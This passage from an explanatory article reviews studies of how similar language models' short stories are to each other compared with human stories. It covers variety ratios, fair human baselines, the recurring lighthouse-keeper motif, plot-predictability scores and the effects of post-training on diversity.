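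variety ratio = (1 − similarity of model stories) / (1 − similarity of human stories)

If the averages were 0.8 for the model and 0.6 for people, the ratio would be 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the model's stories would be half as varied as people's. The actual ratios were 0.372 for GPT-5.4, 0.446 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.485 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Azad and Baten compared plot summaries instead of full texts, the ratios rose to between 0.509 and 0.594, which suggests that part of the similarity was in the prose.

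By this measure, raising the temperature made all three models' stories more varied, as did giving the model a different personality for each story, drawn from 32 combinations of traits. The temperature result doesn't necessarily contradict Thennal and Hatzel, who tested temperature only on small models and measured only which story was closer.

### What a fair human baseline needs

Two stories written from the same prompt will have something in common whoever writes them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, but its baseline was answers to unrelated requests, which had a typical similarity of about 0.11. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found that answers to the same request had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different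 ideas.

*Artificial Hivemind* treated similarities above 0.8 as convergence. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas exceeded that threshold, while pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often. The original pairs were therefore still more alike, but determining whether models are more alike than people would require human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from crowd workers but excluded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

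Even a large collection of stories cannot show how similar people's stories for the same prompt are if it has only one human story per prompt. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) analysed 51,240 stories that five models had written for *StoryScope*. Across 213 narrative features, such as the narrator's position and how the plot resolves, stories by different models for the same prompt were 41% closer to each other than stories for similar prompts. People's stories would also be closer when they shared a prompt, but *StoryScope* cannot show by how much, because its prompts came from existing human stories and nobody wrote those stories from the prompts.

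A fair baseline needs several people who write from the same prompt without seeing one another's stories. Thennal and Hatzel's 15-minute rule largely ensures this. Azad and Baten describe no such rule, so some of the writers in their data may have read earlier replies and deliberately written something different. This would make human stories look more varied than they would be if people wrote independently.

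The number of authors per prompt matters because n stories make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two authors give one pair and 35 give 595. Thennal and Hatzel had one human pair for each of 44 prompts. Azad and Baten had 1,281 pairs but only three prompts, and their confidence intervals account for the choice of stories but not of prompts. Ten authors on each of 40 prompts would give 1,800 pairs and a much better idea of whether the result holds for other prompts.

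These baselines also compare one model with many people, which is the right comparison for studying what happens when many people use a model instead of writing their own stories. To learn whether a model is less inventive than an individual author, researchers would have to ask the same person for several stories from one prompt. None of these studies did, and one person's stories about a backwards clock might well resemble each other too.

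### Elias and the lighthouse

Models may reuse the same material most often when a prompt gives little detail. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four small models five versions of a bare request, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story". Each model answered each version 1,000 times, producing 20,000 stories in total.

Hamilton and Mimno picked 11 words because they were so common in the stories, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of them. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 called 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The words are much less common in human fiction. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories and 2.7 times per million in novels published from 2007 to 2021. Stories on r/WritingPrompts had similar rates to the novels.

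Hamilton and Mimno then searched OLMo 3's public training data. They found few of the words in its web text, even in fiction. The words were more common in the 78,958 stories used for post-training, but fewer than 4% of those stories contained any. The share was 3.0% in the examples that the model learned to imitate, 8.0% in the preferred answers used for preference training and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning.

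The preference data is therefore a plausible source, but frequency alone can't explain how 8% or 11% became 88%. Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but have not tested, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and leaves harmless tales about lighthouse keepers. They also counted the words only in preferred answers, although preference training depends on the contrast with rejected ones. If "lighthouse" were just as common in the rejected answers, this training would do little to favour it. Retraining OLMo without the roughly 3,000 stories would be a more direct test.

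The figures probably overstate how similar stories are when the prompts are more specific. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems by 16 models and found them repetitive on common topics, but nearly as varied as human poems when the prompt was rare or unusual. A specific premise, such as a forum prompt about a dead exterminator, leaves models less room to default to a character named Elias. Hamilton and Mimno say they saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but they give no figures.

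### Plots that come back

Word overlap is only a rough measure of whether stories share a plot. For *Echoes in AI* (2025), Xu, Jojic and colleagues gave GPT-4 the opening of Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled that ending. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, and in 18 he told him to take the second right.

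Two users who each asked for one continuation would get the same directions at least 28% of the time, since 0.50² + 0.18² = 0.28. The same amount of repetition would come from choosing among at most 3.6 equally likely answers (1 ÷ 0.28).

Xu and colleagues devised a score for how rarely a model repeats each part of a story. They cut forum stories into segments of 50 words. After every segment, a model wrote 20 new continuations from the story so far, and GPT-4 judged whether each contained something like a given later segment. If p(i, j) is the share of continuations written after segment j that contain the events of segment i, then:

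score of segment i = Σⱼ 0.9ʲ · (−log p(i, j)) / Σⱼ 0.9ʲ

The sums run over all segments before i. Early predictions have larger weights because an event that a model can produce from the first 50 words is especially predictable. If the events of segment 3 appear in half of the continuations after segment 1 and in 80% of those after segment 2, the score is (0.9 × 0.69 + 0.81 × 0.22)/1.71, or about 0.47.

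Human stories scored much higher than those by GPT-4 and Llama 3 on 50 forum prompts and 50 television episode summaries. Llama's stories scored almost as low when GPT-4 wrote the continuations, so the two models shared many of their plot ideas. Readers also tended to find higher-scoring segments more surprising (correlation 0.55).

The size of the gap depends partly on how events that never appear in the continuations are scored. If an event appears in one of 20 continuations, −log p is 3.0. If it appears in none, −log p is infinite, and Xu and colleagues seem to have replaced the zero probability with one in a million, which gives their highest score of 13.82. The score therefore differs far more between zero and one appearances than between one and 20.

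A more serious limitation is that models wrote all the continuations, even for the human stories. The score shows that people write plots the models rarely produce, but not that people differ from one another. If 100 people had all written that the policeman turned away, all their stories would have scored high. Measuring variety among people would require several human continuations of the same opening.

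On 20 pairs of segments, GPT-4's comparisons of plots had a correlation of 0.85 with people's. The correlation was 0.50 for embeddings and 0.23 for a count of different word sequences. Azad and Baten's embeddings may therefore miss some repeated plots.

### Does post-training make stories less varied?

The usual explanation for this sameness is that post-training makes models favour typical answers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on stories that begin "Once upon a time". The tuned versions wrote less varied stories, and stories from larger tuned models were usually less varied than those from smaller ones.

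Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reached the opposite conclusion on 100 prompts from WritingPrompts, because they also counted quality. A model judge rated each story's quality and each pair's similarity from 0 to 1, and every pair received this score:

effective variety = quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

For example, a base model whose stories have a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2 would score 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.07. A tuned model with a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6 would score 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.26, although its stories are much more alike. In the experiment, models trained on preferences had more effective variety than base models, but less variety when quality was ignored.

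Both results can be true. A base model's stories may differ mainly because many of them make no sense, and Thennal and Hatzel left out the OLMo base model for that reason. But multiplying quality by variety can hide a large loss of variety behind a large gain in quality. Comparing only the good stories from each model would be more informative. Shypula and colleagues did this with computer programs and found that the preference-trained models repeated themselves more.

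Post-training can also reward variety directly. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to prefer good answers that were rare over poor ones that were common. Its stories became 74.6% more diverse, while its win rate stayed similar to that of standard methods. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) had a model write a group of stories for each forum prompt and gave a bonus for differences in genre, style, tone and names. Only stories that reached a minimum quality earned the bonus, so nonsense was not rewarded for being unusual. The paper's measures of diversity rose by more than 9% on average compared with other methods. However, the bonus favours an even spread of genres, including for premises that suit only one or two.

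### Does variety belong in the test?

Fluency and coherence are qualities of a single story. A parent who asks for one bedtime story is no worse off if a thousand other children hear about the same lighthouse keeper. A test that lowered the story's score for this similarity would no longer measure whether the story makes sense.

For a magazine editor who receives 40 submissions about Elias, the sameness is a serious defect, even if each story is good. It also matters to a single user who asks for ten versions in order to choose one. Azad and Baten try to put a number on the cost to writers who use the same model:

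share of distinctiveness lost = 1 − exp(−X × D)

X is the number of other users, and D is the model stories' average similarity minus the human stories'. The formula treats D as the chance that two stories clash. If the model stories average 0.8 and the human stories 0.6, D is 0.2, and a writer loses 18% of the value of being distinctive with one other user and 86% with ten. Azad and Baten did not test this on readers, so the percentages illustrate how the loss could grow but do not measure it.

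It makes sense to report variety separately from fluency and coherence. A combined score could rise because a model's stories became stranger and less coherent, or because it kept writing nearly the same story but wrote it better.

Sameness can still affect the ratings of single stories, but only after raters have read several and noticed it. Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why studies disagree about how creative models are. A story about a clockmaker who finds a letter may seem moving and original the first time a rater reads one, but it won't by the tenth. A model may therefore get higher ratings in a study where each rater reads one of its stories than in a study where each rater reads twenty.
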